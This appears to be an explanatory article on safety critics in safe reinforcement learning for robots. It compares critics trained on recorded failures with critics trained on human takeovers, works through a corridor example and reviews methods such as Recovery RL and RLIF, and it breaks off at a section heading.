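# Safety critics trained on actual failures and on human takeovers

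## What a safety critic estimates and where its labels come from

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely a robot, or other agent that learns by trial and error, is to come to harm if it takes a given action in its current situation. A controller can compare this estimate with a limit before the agent acts, and block or replace the action if the estimate is too high. Safety critics are part of safe reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents that must avoid certain events both during and after training.

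A critic needs examples of the bad event, and these come from two main sources. One is actual failures, such as collisions, falls and dropped objects. The other is takeovers, when a human supervisor stopped the machine or took the controls, usually to prevent a failure. Critics trained on the two sources estimate different probabilities, which is easy to overlook because the same mathematics applies to both.

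### The problem a critic helps to solve

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each time step, the agent observes a state, such as the position of a gripper and of the cup beneath it, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that measures how much the step helped with the task. A policy is the rule that gives the action for each state, often as a probability for every possible action. Many tasks stop at a terminal state, and the steps from the start to that state make up an episode. The process is a Markov decision process if the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

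The agent normally maximises the return. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines this as the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps adds 0.86 to the return.

A designer could try to include safety in the reward by attaching a large negative reward to every failure. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (first published in a journal in 2005), were not satisfied with this because, although the resulting policy will generally avoid failures, the remaining probability of failure is unknown and the designer can't limit it directly. In their example of a chemical plant, the return is the plant's yield, and it seems wrong to them to include an explosion that might kill people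 in the same figure.

Their alternative separates risk from return. Some terminal states are error states and others are harmless. The risk of a state under a policy is the probability that an episode starting there ends in an error state. The agent must maximise the return while keeping the risk below a threshold that the user chooses. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) adopts the same definition and counts damage to the agent, the learning system or anything outside it as an error.

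This is a special case of a more general framework, the constrained Markov decision process, in which the environment returns one or more costs alongside the reward and the policy must keep the expected total of each cost within a limit. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999 and spell out the connection: if the cost is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 everywhere else, the expected total is essentially the probability of failure. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, whose algorithm hands control to a second policy when the estimated risk is too high, write the problem in this form:

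maximise the expected return of policy π, subject to Q(s₀, a₀) ≤ ε

Here Q(s₀, a₀) is the risk from the first state and action, and ε is the risk threshold. Without discounting, an ε of 0.05 permits a failure in one episode out of twenty, which is weaker than a ban on failure. Kushwaha and colleagues list constraints that must hold at every step as a separate and harder class, which engineers often enforce with a filter outside the learning algorithm.

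### The recursion

The constraint is of little use without a value for Q, which usually can't be calculated from first principles for a real machine. The critic therefore learns to estimate Q from experience.

Let c be 1 if the bad event has happened in state s and 0 if it has not, and suppose that the event ends the episode. Let Q(s, a) be the probability that the event happens now or later if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. If c = 1, the event has already happened and Q is 1. If c = 0, the agent moves to some next state s′ and picks a next action a′, and the probability from that point on is, by definition, Q(s′, a′). Averaging over everything that might come next gives the value for the present step. One line covers both cases:

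Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · E[Q(s′, a′)]

where E stands for that average. Equations of this type, which express a value now through the value one step later, are known as Bellman equations.

Because the event ends the episode, a cost of 1 can occur at most once. An episode's total cost is therefore either 0 or 1, and its average is the fraction of episodes in which the event occurs. If a robot could fail several times in an episode and carry on, the total cost would count failures, and its average could exceed 1. Geibel and Wysotzki use the fact that the total is always 0 or 1 to prove that risk is an ordinary value function with a discount of 1. *Assured RL* (2020) derives a closely related equation, in which the probability of a violation is the expected damage on the first transition plus the average probability of damage from the next state.

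Most working critics add a risk discount γ:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train their critic on this equation, and Thananjeyan and colleagues follow them. Training needs no model of the machine. The agent stores each transition as a state, an action, a next state and the value of c. For every stored transition, the learning algorithm computes the right-hand side from its current estimates and adjusts a neural network to bring the left-hand side closer to it. States just before a failure therefore acquire high values first, then the states before those.

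A corridor with three cells is enough to show the arithmetic. A robot stands 3, 2 or 1 cells from a drop. At each step it moves one cell nearer with probability 0.5, and otherwise it leaves the corridor safely and the episode ends. From cell 1, the next move nearer takes it over the edge. The robot has only one action, so Q depends on the cell alone. With no discount and no supervisor:

- from cell 1, Q = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5
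- from cell 2, Q = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- from cell 3, Q = 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125

A discount of 0.9 turns these into 0.45, about 0.20 and about 0.09. The estimate falls by 10 per cent at cell 1 and 27 per cent at cell 3, so discounting reduces it more when the danger is further away. *Reinforcement Learning* suggests interpreting the discount γ as an assumption that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. A discounted critic then estimates the probability that the bad event happens before the interaction ends at random.

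Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* that the discount makes the critic less accurate, and that engineers then compensate with cautious thresholds that restrict what the agent can explore. Without the discount, however, the equation can have more than one solution. For a robot that circles a safe room forever, the undiscounted equation reduces to Q = Q, which any number satisfies. In the deterministic version that Castellano and colleagues study, one false solution marks every state as unsafe. The corridor does not have this problem because every episode there ends within three steps.

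### Danger that builds up over several steps

It would be simpler to train a classifier to predict whether the bad event will happen on the very next step, which takes only ordinary supervised learning and no recursion. In the corridor, this classifier would output 0 at cells 3 and 2 and 0.5 at cell 1. The robot would therefore get no warning until cell 1, where half of all outcomes are falls.

A classifier may flag a failure too late for anyone to prevent it. Castellano and colleagues give the example of a car one metre from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which will hit the wall whatever the driver does. A classifier that flags the car at that moment is accurate, but its warning comes too late to prevent the crash. Srinivasan and colleagues make the more general point that a binary classifier would be enough to predict the label of a single time step, but estimating the cumulative probability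 of failure requires reasoning over the steps that follow.

Whether one step of foresight is enough depends on the hazard. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person watch an agent play Atari games for about four and a half hours and block each catastrophic action, then trained a one-step classifier to imitate the blocking. They deliberately chose catastrophes that a player can still avoid at the last moment, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. The classifier prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and in Road Runner the scheme cut the rate of deaths from 0.005 per frame, with no oversight, to 0.0001. They left out catastrophes such as losing a point in Pong, where the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier. With a robot arm that has momentum or a car at speed, a last-moment correction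 will often be too late, so one step of foresight will not be enough.

### A takeover in place of a failure

The derivation of the recursion holds for any binary event that ends the episode. The result is a failure critic if c marks a recorded failure, and a takeover critic if c marks a human takeover and the episode ends when the person steps in. The takeover critic estimates the probability that the supervisor will take over, now or later, if the agent takes a given action and then follows its policy.

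*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) uses almost exactly this arrangement. It describes the supervisor by a takeover rule φ(s, a), the probability of an intervention given the state and the action. An emergency stop ends the run, and each transition is labeled −1 if the stop came and 0 otherwise. With the sign reversed, the discounted sum of those labels under a fixed policy is the Q of the recursion, with a takeover as the event. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) had earlier put the same −1 on the transition just before a person intervenes. There, the person can hand control back and the episode continues, so it may contain several interventions, and the sum is a discounted count that need not stay below 1.

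Takeovers need the recursion for the same reason that failures do. Pronovost and colleagues point out that an action may have no chance of triggering an intervention now but still lead to states where one is unavoidable. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The car would do better to learn to avoid the situations that made the braking necessary than to learn to brake hard at that instant.

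Other methods predict future takeovers without the recursion. *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) trained a network for a sidewalk robot that takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts the probability, at each future step, that a person will have switched off the autonomy. The predictions extend several steps ahead, but they apply to a particular plan rather than to a policy.

If a supervisor watches the corridor and always takes over when the robot reaches cell 1, the label c is 1 there, and the recursion gives takeover probabilities of 1 at cell 1, 0.5 at cell 2 and 0.25 at cell 3.

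| Cells from the drop | Fall on the next step, no supervisor | Fall at any time, no supervisor | Takeover at any time, supervisor acts at cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The robot and the corridor are the same in every column. The chance of falling depends on the robot, its policy and its surroundings, while the chance of a takeover also depends on the supervisor. If a more nervous supervisor stepped in at cell 2, the takeover probability for a robot at cell 3 would rise to 0.5, but an unsupervised robot would fall exactly as often as before.

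Each takeover probability here is twice the chance of falling, because half of the robots in cell 1 would have fallen without the supervisor. When the supervisor is at work, no robot goes beyond that cell, so this fraction can't be estimated from the data (statisticians call such a loss censoring). The takeover probabilities therefore can't be converted into chances of falling from those data alone.

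In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one model for a 16-jointed robot hand to predict failures and takeovers separately. One output predicts termination, which covers drops and slips, and the other predicts whether the operator will be in control at the next step. The researchers note that operators usually step in before a terminal failure, so the takeover output provides the earlier signal. They keep this output out of the equation that estimates the return because it predicts what the operator will do, not how well the task will go.

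Their takeover output predicts only one step ahead, but the corridor example suggests that this can still help. At cell 2, a one-step predictor of falls gives 0, while a one-step predictor of takeovers gives 0.5, because the supervisor has already looked some way ahead. At cell 3, both give 0.

In practice, the two labels overlap. The person who followed the robot of Kahn and colleagues switched off the autonomy when the robot was approaching a failure or already in one, so some of the recorded takeovers are also failures. The operator in the experiments of Yin and colleagues had instructions to step in only when the hand was about to drop the object or leave its workspace, which should keep takeovers closer to real failures than those of an operator free to choose when to step in.

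### What the choice of label affects

Suppose an engineer halts the robot whenever the estimate exceeds 0.3. With the failure critic, the robot may continue from cells 3 and 2 but must stop at cell 1. With the takeover critic, it must stop at cell 2, although three out of four robots would have left that cell unharmed. The engineer could raise the threshold for the takeover critic, but would need some way of knowing by how much. So one question is how conservative each critic is, meaning how often it blocks actions that would have been safe.

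Another question is which critic's labels cost less to collect, counting both broken hardware and hours of human attention. To train a failure critic, somebody has to let the robot fall or find failures from elsewhere. A takeover critic requires a person who watches the robot and is ready to act.

A failure critic estimates the risk of failure under one policy. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that data from a mixture of policies, including reckless ones from early in training, can make the critic too pessimistic about a careful policy. A takeover critic's estimates depend on the supervisor's habits as well as the policy. How far an engineer can trust either critic after a change of policy, task, machine or supervisor remains an open question.

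## Critics trained on recorded failures

Much of the work on failure critics for robots builds on Recovery RL, an algorithm by Thananjeyan and colleagues that switches between two policies. The task policy chooses actions to reach the goal without accounting for danger, and the recovery policy takes control when the estimated risk is too high.

### How Recovery RL works

Before the robot attempts its task, the engineers collect an offline set of transitions. The robot fails in some of them, and the paper calls these failures constraint violations. The data must include ways of failing, but they don't have to show the task done well, or at all. Without these data, the robot could learn about collisions only by colliding while it explores, when nobody controls how hard or how often it hits things.

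The critic trains on this set with the recursion described earlier, and the recovery policy then learns to choose actions that the critic rates as low-risk. Thananjeyan and colleagues built two versions of the recovery policy. In the model-free version, a network outputs the action directly. In the model-based version, the robot also learns to predict the effects of its actions and plans several steps ahead to find the sequence with the lowest total risk. Because the critic and the recovery policy both train in advance, the robot has some protection even during its first attempt at the task.

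During task training, the task policy proposes an action a in state s, and the critic's estimate decides what happens next:

- if Q(s, a) ≤ ε, the robot executes the proposed action
- if Q(s, a) > ε, the robot executes an action from the recovery policy instead

The critic rates the action as well as the state, so the recovery policy can take over while the robot is still in a safe state. If the critic rated only states, recovery couldn't begin until the robot reached an unsafe one. Q is the risk under the two policies together, because the recovery policy can always take over from the task policy.

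Each step goes into two memories, which can record different actions. Suppose the task policy proposes to move an arm forward, the estimated risk is too high, and the recovery policy moves the arm back instead. The critic's memory stores the backward action and the fact that nothing failed. The task policy's memory stores the proposed forward action, together with the backward movement and the reward that followed.

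The task policy needs this relabelling. If its memory held only executed actions, it would have no data on what follows when it proposes to move forward at that spot, and it might go on proposing it. With relabelling, the recovery policy becomes part of the environment, as if something near the obstacle pushed the arm back. The critic must be trained on the executed action, because relabelled data would teach it that moving towards the obstacle is harmless.

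The critic and both policies keep training after every step. The offline set contains only the failures the engineers thought of, and the risk changes as the task policy improves.

### What the experiments measured

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the algorithm in six simulated domains. In two open navigation tasks and a maze, the agent must avoid obstacles and walls. In a second maze, the agent sees only images. In the two Object Extraction tasks, a gripper must lift a red block out from among others without toppling any. One of these tasks adds a second arm that moves through the workspace. The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a delicate and expensive surgical robot. The robot had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 mm of a target without touching plastic obstacles, using images from an overhead camera.

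The measure was the ratio of successes to violations over all of training, with 1 added to both counts to avoid division by zero. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation (10 random seeds per method) and about 3 times on the robot (3 runs).

The ratio can favour caution. An agent with 99 successes and 9 violations scores 10, while an agent with 19 successes and no violations scores 20 with about a fifth as many successes. The separate counts suggest that this did not decide the result. Recovery RL had among the fewest violations in every simulated domain, and it matched or beat the next best method on successes in every domain except the task with the moving arm. The robot experiment provides weaker evidence because it compared Recovery RL only with an agent that ignored constraints and one that added a penalty to its objective for estimated risk.

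Four of the five earlier safety methods in the simulations used the same pretrained critic as Recovery RL. Recovery RL's gains over those four therefore come from handing control to a separate policy and are not evidence that this critic is more accurate than another.

The researchers also removed components one at a time in Object Extraction. Performance was much worse without pretraining, and the robot rarely completed the task without relabelling. Freezing the critic and the recovery policy after pretraining hurt performance much less, so the offline data contained most of the information needed to train them for this task.

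### Where the remaining failures came from

This system can fail in two ways. The critic may rate a dangerous action as safe, so the recovery policy never gets control, or the recovery policy may have control and still fail. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore measured the share of violations that happened while the recovery policy was active. The two open navigation tasks had too few violations for this figure to mean much.

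| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Object Extraction | 95% | 98% |
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze, from images | 72% | 58% |
| Object Extraction with moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot, from images | 0% | not run |

In Object Extraction, about 98 per cent of the violations happened with model-based recovery already active. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not prevent the failure. The researchers find this encouraging because the critic's output could also be used to call a human supervisor in tasks where recovery is hard to learn. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not active for any of the violations, so the critic had failed to detect the danger.

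The researchers note that a failure counts against the recovery policy even if the critic raised the alarm too late. The 98 per cent is therefore an upper limit on the share of failures caused by the recovery policy. The figure also depends on how often the recovery policy is active, and would be 100 per cent if the critic raised the alarm at every step.

Working from images seems to be partly why the critic has difficulty. The share is lower in the image maze than in the ordinary maze, and the surgical robot also worked from images. The robot's failure labels came from a neural network that the researchers had trained to detect collisions, so any collision the network missed would have entered the critic's data as a safe step.

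### Staged failures

Most of the failures in the offline sets really happened, but the researchers caused them deliberately. For the navigation tasks and the surgical robot, they started the agent in random places and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For Object Extraction, they guided the gripper towards the red block and added random noise to its movements once it was close, which made toppling likely.

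A critic can still learn a lot from staged failures, because a collision has the same physical consequences whoever caused it. The training data also doesn't have to come from the policy being evaluated, because the recursion uses the recorded next state but takes the next action from that policy. A run that someone steered into a wall can therefore help the critic evaluate a policy that seldom goes near walls.

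Recorded failures are a poor guide to how often failures happen. If an engineer records robots in the corridor with the drop and keeps only the runs that end in a fall, every recorded move goes one cell nearer to the drop. An undiscounted critic then learns a risk of 1 at all three cells, although the true values are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. For the output to be a probability, the data must also include runs that ended safely, in realistic proportions.

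Staged data can also lack the examples most useful for training the critic. If every recorded approach to an obstacle ends in a collision, the data don't show the robot braking or turning away at the same spot, and the critic has to extrapolate. A trained policy may also fail in ways quite unlike the staged failures, for example by knocking over a neighbouring block in the middle of an otherwise good grasp. Online updates can fill such gaps, but partly through the real failures that the offline set was supposed to prevent. These updates added little in Object Extraction, but the staged failures there were clumsy attempts at the real task. Someone driving a robot straight at a wall probably produces behaviour less like that of a trained policy.

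A robot's own attempts may produce failures that are much alike. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, collected a million transitions from an ordinary learning agent and found that its failures tended to be similar. They added another million from random actions to make the failures more diverse.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) provides some direct evidence about variety in the training data. In its simulated task, a point must travel around a block to reach a goal. One agent learned from 200 runs by hand-written controllers, half of which headed for the goal and half for the block. Another learned from 200 runs by a policy trained to behave in varied ways. The agent trained on the controllers' runs did better at first, but after 50 episodes of further training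 the other agent treated a larger region as safe. The researchers conclude that variety helps an agent widen its exploration safely. The two datasets differed in their runs to the goal as well as in their collisions, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of staging the failures. The method also learns a set of safe states instead of a critic of the Recovery RL type.

### Whose failures the critic predicts

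Later researchers have disagreed about which policy's risk the critic should estimate. Zhang and colleagues argue that Recovery RL's critic in effect evaluates the task policy, which is still untrained during pretraining and so makes almost everything look dangerous. They compare this to a learner driver who goes off a narrow road several times, decides that narrow roads are too dangerous, and never practises on them again. The learner could keep practising if an expert were ready to take the wheel.

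Their critic therefore estimates the probability of failure if the recovery policy takes control after the proposed action. With a perfect recovery policy and no randomness, a suitable threshold on this probability blocks exactly the actions that lead to a dead end, meaning a state from which every policy fails.

In simulated navigation tasks that end at the first violation, the change made a large difference. In one, a simple robot had to reach a series of goals among hazards. The average reward rose from 1.2 with Recovery RL to 14.1, and violations during training fell from 408 to 236. An agent with no safety mechanism had 12,375. With a four-legged robot, however, the rewards were about equal, and training produced 706 violations with the new critic against 546 with Recovery RL.

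*SAC-Loco* (2025) applies a similar idea to a four-legged robot and needs no recursion. Its training procedure disturbs the walking robot, waits for it to fall, and stores the observations from the 150 steps before the fall. It then restarts the robot from each stored situation under the recovery policy and labels the situation by whether the robot recovers. A classifier learns to predict these labels. The falls come from the robot's own walking policy, so nobody has to steer the robot into falling. However, the restarts make the method much easier to use in a simulator than on a real robot.

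Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, chose yet another policy. Their training has three stages:

1. The robot acts at random, and the critic learns the risk of failure under this random policy.
2. The recovery policy trains with the negative of the critic's estimate as its reward.
3. The task policy trains with the same switch as in Recovery RL.

A competent robot does not move at random, so the estimates in this scheme differ from the risk it will actually face. They work more like a measure of how close the robot is to trouble, taking into account the direction of its next action. Another advantage is that the critic and the recovery policy use no information about the task, so in principle the same pair could be used for several tasks.

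In a simulated navigation task, Wang and colleagues compared this critic with two others. It led to more reward and fewer violations than a critic that used the distance to the nearest obstacle. A critic that estimated risk under the recovery policy, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, did worst of the three. The training data may explain the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues used a fixed dataset with plenty of failures, while Wang and colleagues trained the recovery policy directly to avoid failures. As such a policy improves, it produces fewer failures for its critic to learn from. Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they show that the recovery policy's critic gave uneven estimates around an obstacle, while the estimates of the random policy's critic fell off smoothly in all directions.

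The published comparison with an unprotected agent covers only the task training, so it leaves out collisions from the random stage. On a physical robot, the damage from those collisions would also need repair.

Wang and colleagues also describe a problem with switching between policies. If an obstacle stands between the robot and its goal, the task policy pushes the robot forward, the recovery policy pushes it back, and it can end up moving back and forth at the edge of the danger zone. They found this could happen even after training had converged. To address it, they added a bonus reward in risky states when the task policy's action points the same way as the recovery policy's. They tested the finished task policies with the recovery policy switched off. The cost from violations was 15.8 for an agent trained without any protection, 8.0 for one trained with the recovery policy, and 4.3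 or 5.8 with the bonus, depending on its form, while rewards were similar in all cases.

### Pretrained critics for fine-tuning robots

Robots now often start with a policy learned from human demonstrations, which reinforcement learning then improves on the real machine. Such a policy is competent from the start but still has to explore, so a failure critic must be ready before fine-tuning begins.

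The closest recent successor to Recovery RL comes from Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*. They replace the critic with a world model, a network that predicts what the robot will observe after each action. Before the robot acts, the model simulates the task policy for a few steps and predicts a failure value c at each of them. The estimated risk is

C = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … + γᴴc_H

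where H is the number of steps ahead and γ is the risk discount. If C exceeds the threshold, a pretrained recovery policy acts instead. Both the world model and the recovery policy stay fixed during fine-tuning. This critic can't foresee a hazard more than H steps away, but the researchers found a short horizon sufficient for their tasks.

They call the events they want to avoid "intervention-requiring failures", which are easy to confuse with takeovers. In their experiments, however, the label records a failure, such as a ball rolling out of reach, that a person then has to fix.

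To address the problem of staging, Li and colleagues added noise to the pretrained policy in simulation and collected the resulting failures. These should resemble the failures of a policy that explores during fine-tuning. Across four tasks with a simulated arm, failed episodes fell by 43.6 per cent on average compared with the same fine-tuning method without protection. When they replaced the world model with Recovery RL's critic, failures rose by 14 to 92 per cent, with the largest increase in a task with a rolling ball. The smallest increase was well within the variation between runs. Even with the world model, there were still roughly 880 to 3,400 failed episodes per task in a million steps of fine-tuning.

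On a real Franka arm, failures fell by 73.1 per cent across three tasks, and average performance rose by 11.3 per cent. The trials were short, with 50 episodes per task. The failure data were again staged, with an operator steering the arm into failures the researchers expected.

A critic can also guard against failures that its data don't cover by estimating the uncertainty of its output. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, train a failure critic that outputs a distribution over possible risk values instead of a single number. The distribution is wide where training examples are few. The recovery policy takes control if the estimated risk or its uncertainty is too high. To check that the uncertainty reflects missing data, they trained the critic on 10, 50 and 100 per cent of 200 recorded runs from one region where failures occur, and the uncertainty there fell as the amount of data increased.

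Their main comparison isolates the critic's effect unusually well, because the rival system had the same recovery policy and differed only in its critic, which gave a single estimate like Recovery RL's. The table shows the average number of unsafe events over a whole training run.

| Task | Single estimate | Risk and uncertainty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling a block from a stack (simulated) | 220 | 154 | 30.0% |
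| Placing a nut on a peg (simulated) | 358 | 310 | 13.4% |
| Inserting a USB plug (real robot) | 35 | 15 | 57.1% |

The USB figures come from three sessions of three hours for each method, and the final success rate was 83 per cent against 68. When Shithil and Liu kept the new critic but ignored its uncertainty, the counts were 234, 360 and 32, about the same as with the single estimate. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from handing over control in unfamiliar situations, which an offline set of failures is most likely to miss.

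Relabelling is also an issue in fine-tuning. Recovery RL's task policy learns off-policy, so it can use data from other policies. Many fine-tuning methods are on-policy and assume that the policy itself chose every action in the data. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) argue that relabelling is coherent off-policy but biases an on-policy update. When the recovery policy chooses the action, their method excludes that step from the policy update but still counts the rewards that follow. Their system uses a safe region that the designer sets by hand instead of a learned critic, but the correction concerns only the policy update. In a simulated walking task where recovery often failed, their method reached the target performance with all ten random seeds, while five alternatives did not reach it with any seed.

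Li and colleagues' method is on-policy, but it treats the recovery policy's actions as if the task policy had chosen them. They argue that this helps, assuming that safe actions also serve the task better on average than risky ones. That assumption seems reasonable when a collision ruins the attempt, but less so when the quickest route passes close to something fragile. Shithil and Liu use an off-policy method and also store the executed actions. Their robot learned well without relabelling, perhaps because it started from 50 successful demonstrations. By contrast, Recovery RL hardly learned at all without relabelling.

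Other researchers are trying to avoid using recorded failures, especially for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *SafeDojo* (2026) fine-tunes such a model inside a world model that generates video, where a small network predicts the probability of contact at each step. The robot can practise without breaking anything, but the predicted contacts are only as realistic as the generated video. *ShieldVLA* (2026) uses another AI model to score the safety of visual input against a written rubric. The critic learns from these scores where the robot can still operate safely. Over five benchmarks, this cut the total safety cost by 57 per cent on average and raised the success rate by 0.13 over SafeVLA, an earlier method. The critic's quality depends on how well the other model scores safety, much as a takeover critic's quality depends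 on its supervisor's judgement.

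## Critics trained on human takeovers

A takeover marks a moment when a supervisor was unwilling to let the robot continue. Researchers have used takeovers as a training signal in three main ways, which differ in the action they label and in how far into the future the resulting estimate extends.

| Training signal | What the network learns to match |
|---|---|
| Classifier of blocked actions | p(s, a) = 1 if the human blocked action a in state s, otherwise 0 |
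| Penalty in the value function | Q(s, a) = r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where r is −1 on the step before a takeover and otherwise 0 |
| Predictor of the next step | p(s, a) = 1 if the human is in control one step after action a, otherwise 0 |

The classifier and the predictor each output a probability p and train with the cross-entropy loss. The loss is −log p when the correct answer is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. The value function trains on the squared difference between the two sides of its equation. It is the only one of these networks that fits the full definition of a takeover critic, because the others don't account for takeovers more than one step away.

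### A classifier that replaces the supervisor

The Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues, described earlier, used the first of these signals. During the oversight phase, the game ran slowly enough for a person to block each catastrophic action and substitute a safe one, and each time the agent received a penalty instead of the game's reward. A classifier trained on the person's decisions, called the blocker, then took over, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

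A missed catastrophe is much worse than a false alarm. The blocking threshold can therefore start very low, so that the classifier blocks many safe actions, and then rise until the agent can learn the game.

Without oversight, the agent caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. In Pong, the blocker prevented every catastrophe after training on only about 120 examples of a catastrophic action. It also prevented every catastrophe in Space Invaders, where a catastrophe meant shooting the player's own defensive barriers. It missed some in Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level, because an agent that keeps learning can come across dangerous actions unlike any that the human blocked.

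Saunders and colleagues also trained an agent that received the penalty but had no blocker. In Pong, the agent never stopped causing catastrophes, even though the penalty was larger than the most reward it could get in an episode. To find out why, they measured how often a trained agent attempted a catastrophic action. The rate was 0.012 per episode while the agent kept learning, 0.003 once learning stopped, and zero when the agent also stopped choosing actions at random. Removing the randomness while learning continued did not help. The agent had apparently learned to avoid the catastrophe, stopped seeing examples of it, and forgotten how bad it was. A separate blocker whose training has ended can't forget in this way.

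The number of labels a blocker needs depends partly on which agent the human supervises. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) compared two blockers in a small grid world where the agent must not step into water. One was trained on a person's supervision of an ordinary learning agent, and the other on supervision of a planner that used a learned model to predict the results of its actions. After 1,000 supervised steps, the blocker trained on the planner matched the human's labels on 89 per cent of test examples and caught every dangerous action. The other matched 78 per cent of the labels and caught 96 per cent of dangerous actions. The researchers think the planner's data covered the situations better.

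After 500 steps with the ordinary agent, the blocker caught 98 per cent of dangerous actions, but only 53 per cent of the actions it blocked were dangerous. Judging by the accuracy figures, about half of the test examples were dangerous, so this blocker was little better than one that blocks everything.

### A penalty passed back through the value function

A classifier can learn from an action that the human stopped because it needs no information about what would have happened next, but a value function needs that information. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) explains that when a human overrides the agent, the next state results from the human's action, and nobody knows where the agent's own action would have led. A reward of −1 for the agent's action therefore has no next state to go with it.

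RLIF (Luo and colleagues) avoids the problem by putting the −1 on the previous step, which the agent did carry out. Peng and colleagues instead train Q directly towards −1 for the overridden action and +1 for the human's action, then use the recursion, without any reward, to spread these values to other states.

In RLIF, the takeover penalty is the only reward. There is no threshold and no recovery policy, and the robot simply learns to choose the actions with the highest Q, which means the fewest expected takeovers. It can learn a task in this way only if the supervisor also steps in when the robot is performing badly without being in danger. Luo and colleagues write this assumption as a takeover rule:

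- the probability of a takeover is β if Q_ref(s, a_human) > Q_ref(s, a_robot) + δ
- otherwise it is 1 − β

Q_ref is the supervisor's judgement of how well an action serves the task, a_human is what the supervisor would do, and δ is how much worse the robot's action must be before the supervisor reacts. In the simulations, β was about 0.95, so the supervisor missed about 5% of bad actions and interrupted about 5% of acceptable ones. Under this rule, danger matters only if it makes the task go worse, so a critic trained on such takeovers will rate clumsy as well as dangerous behaviour as high-risk.

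The rule also separates judgement from skill, since a person may notice a bad grasp without being able to do better. Luo and colleagues varied both judgement and skill in a simulated walking task. The table shows the robot's final score, where 100 is the level of a reference expert.

| Supervisor's own skill | Judgement at level 10 | Judgement at level 60 | Judgement at level 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
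| About 20 | 33.6 | 66.8 | 102.9 |
| About 110 | 78.9 | 85.9 | 109.0 |

A supervisor who could score only about 20 trained a robot that scored 103 by judging well when to take over. When the same supervisor took over at random moments, the robot scored 19, so nearly all of the useful information was in the timing. But a robot trained by a highly skilled supervisor who took over at random still scored 107. That robot must have learned mainly from the good movements in the data. The timing of takeovers seems to matter most when the corrections are poor.

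Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one:

V* − V ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_human) + δε / (1 − γ)

Each V is the average return on the real task: V* for the best policy, V for the learned one, V_human for the supervisor's own, and V_ref for the policy the supervisor uses as a standard. The number ε measures how often the learned policy acts differently from the supervisor or the standard. The learned policy is thus worse than the better of the supervisor's own policy and the standard by at most the last term. With γ = 0.99, that term equals 100 · δε, so even a fairly tolerant supervisor can make the guarantee weak. The proof also assumes that the supervisor would not object to their own actions.

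On a real robot arm, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. It succeeded in every test after six rounds of training, or about 20 minutes. It also unfolded a cloth in 95 per cent of tests after seven rounds. The operator stepped in whenever the policy seemed to be performing poorly, as the takeover rule assumes. These experiments don't cover a supervisor who reacts only to danger, and who would therefore never take over from a robot that stands still.

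A designer can also give takeovers their own value function, alongside the one for the task. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, train a simulated car to maximise Q − Q_int, plus a term that encourages exploration. Q is trained to reflect which actions the human prefers, and Q_int estimates the future penalty for takeovers with its own recursion. Only the first step of each takeover is penalised.

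When that cost was always 1, the trained car stayed where it started and never reached its destination. The researchers blame late reactions, because the penalty may fall on an action with which the car was already saving itself. They therefore made the cost depend on the difference between the two actions:

C = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between the agent's action and the human's, each written as a vector of steering and acceleration. The cost is close to zero if the car was already doing what the human then did. With this change, the car reached its destination in 83 per cent of test episodes. Leaving out the takeover cost altogether was no better than the constant cost. The car drove straight for the edge of the road, since it had learned that human control led to high values. Li, Peng and Zhou trained each of these failed versions only once.

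### A predictor of the next takeover

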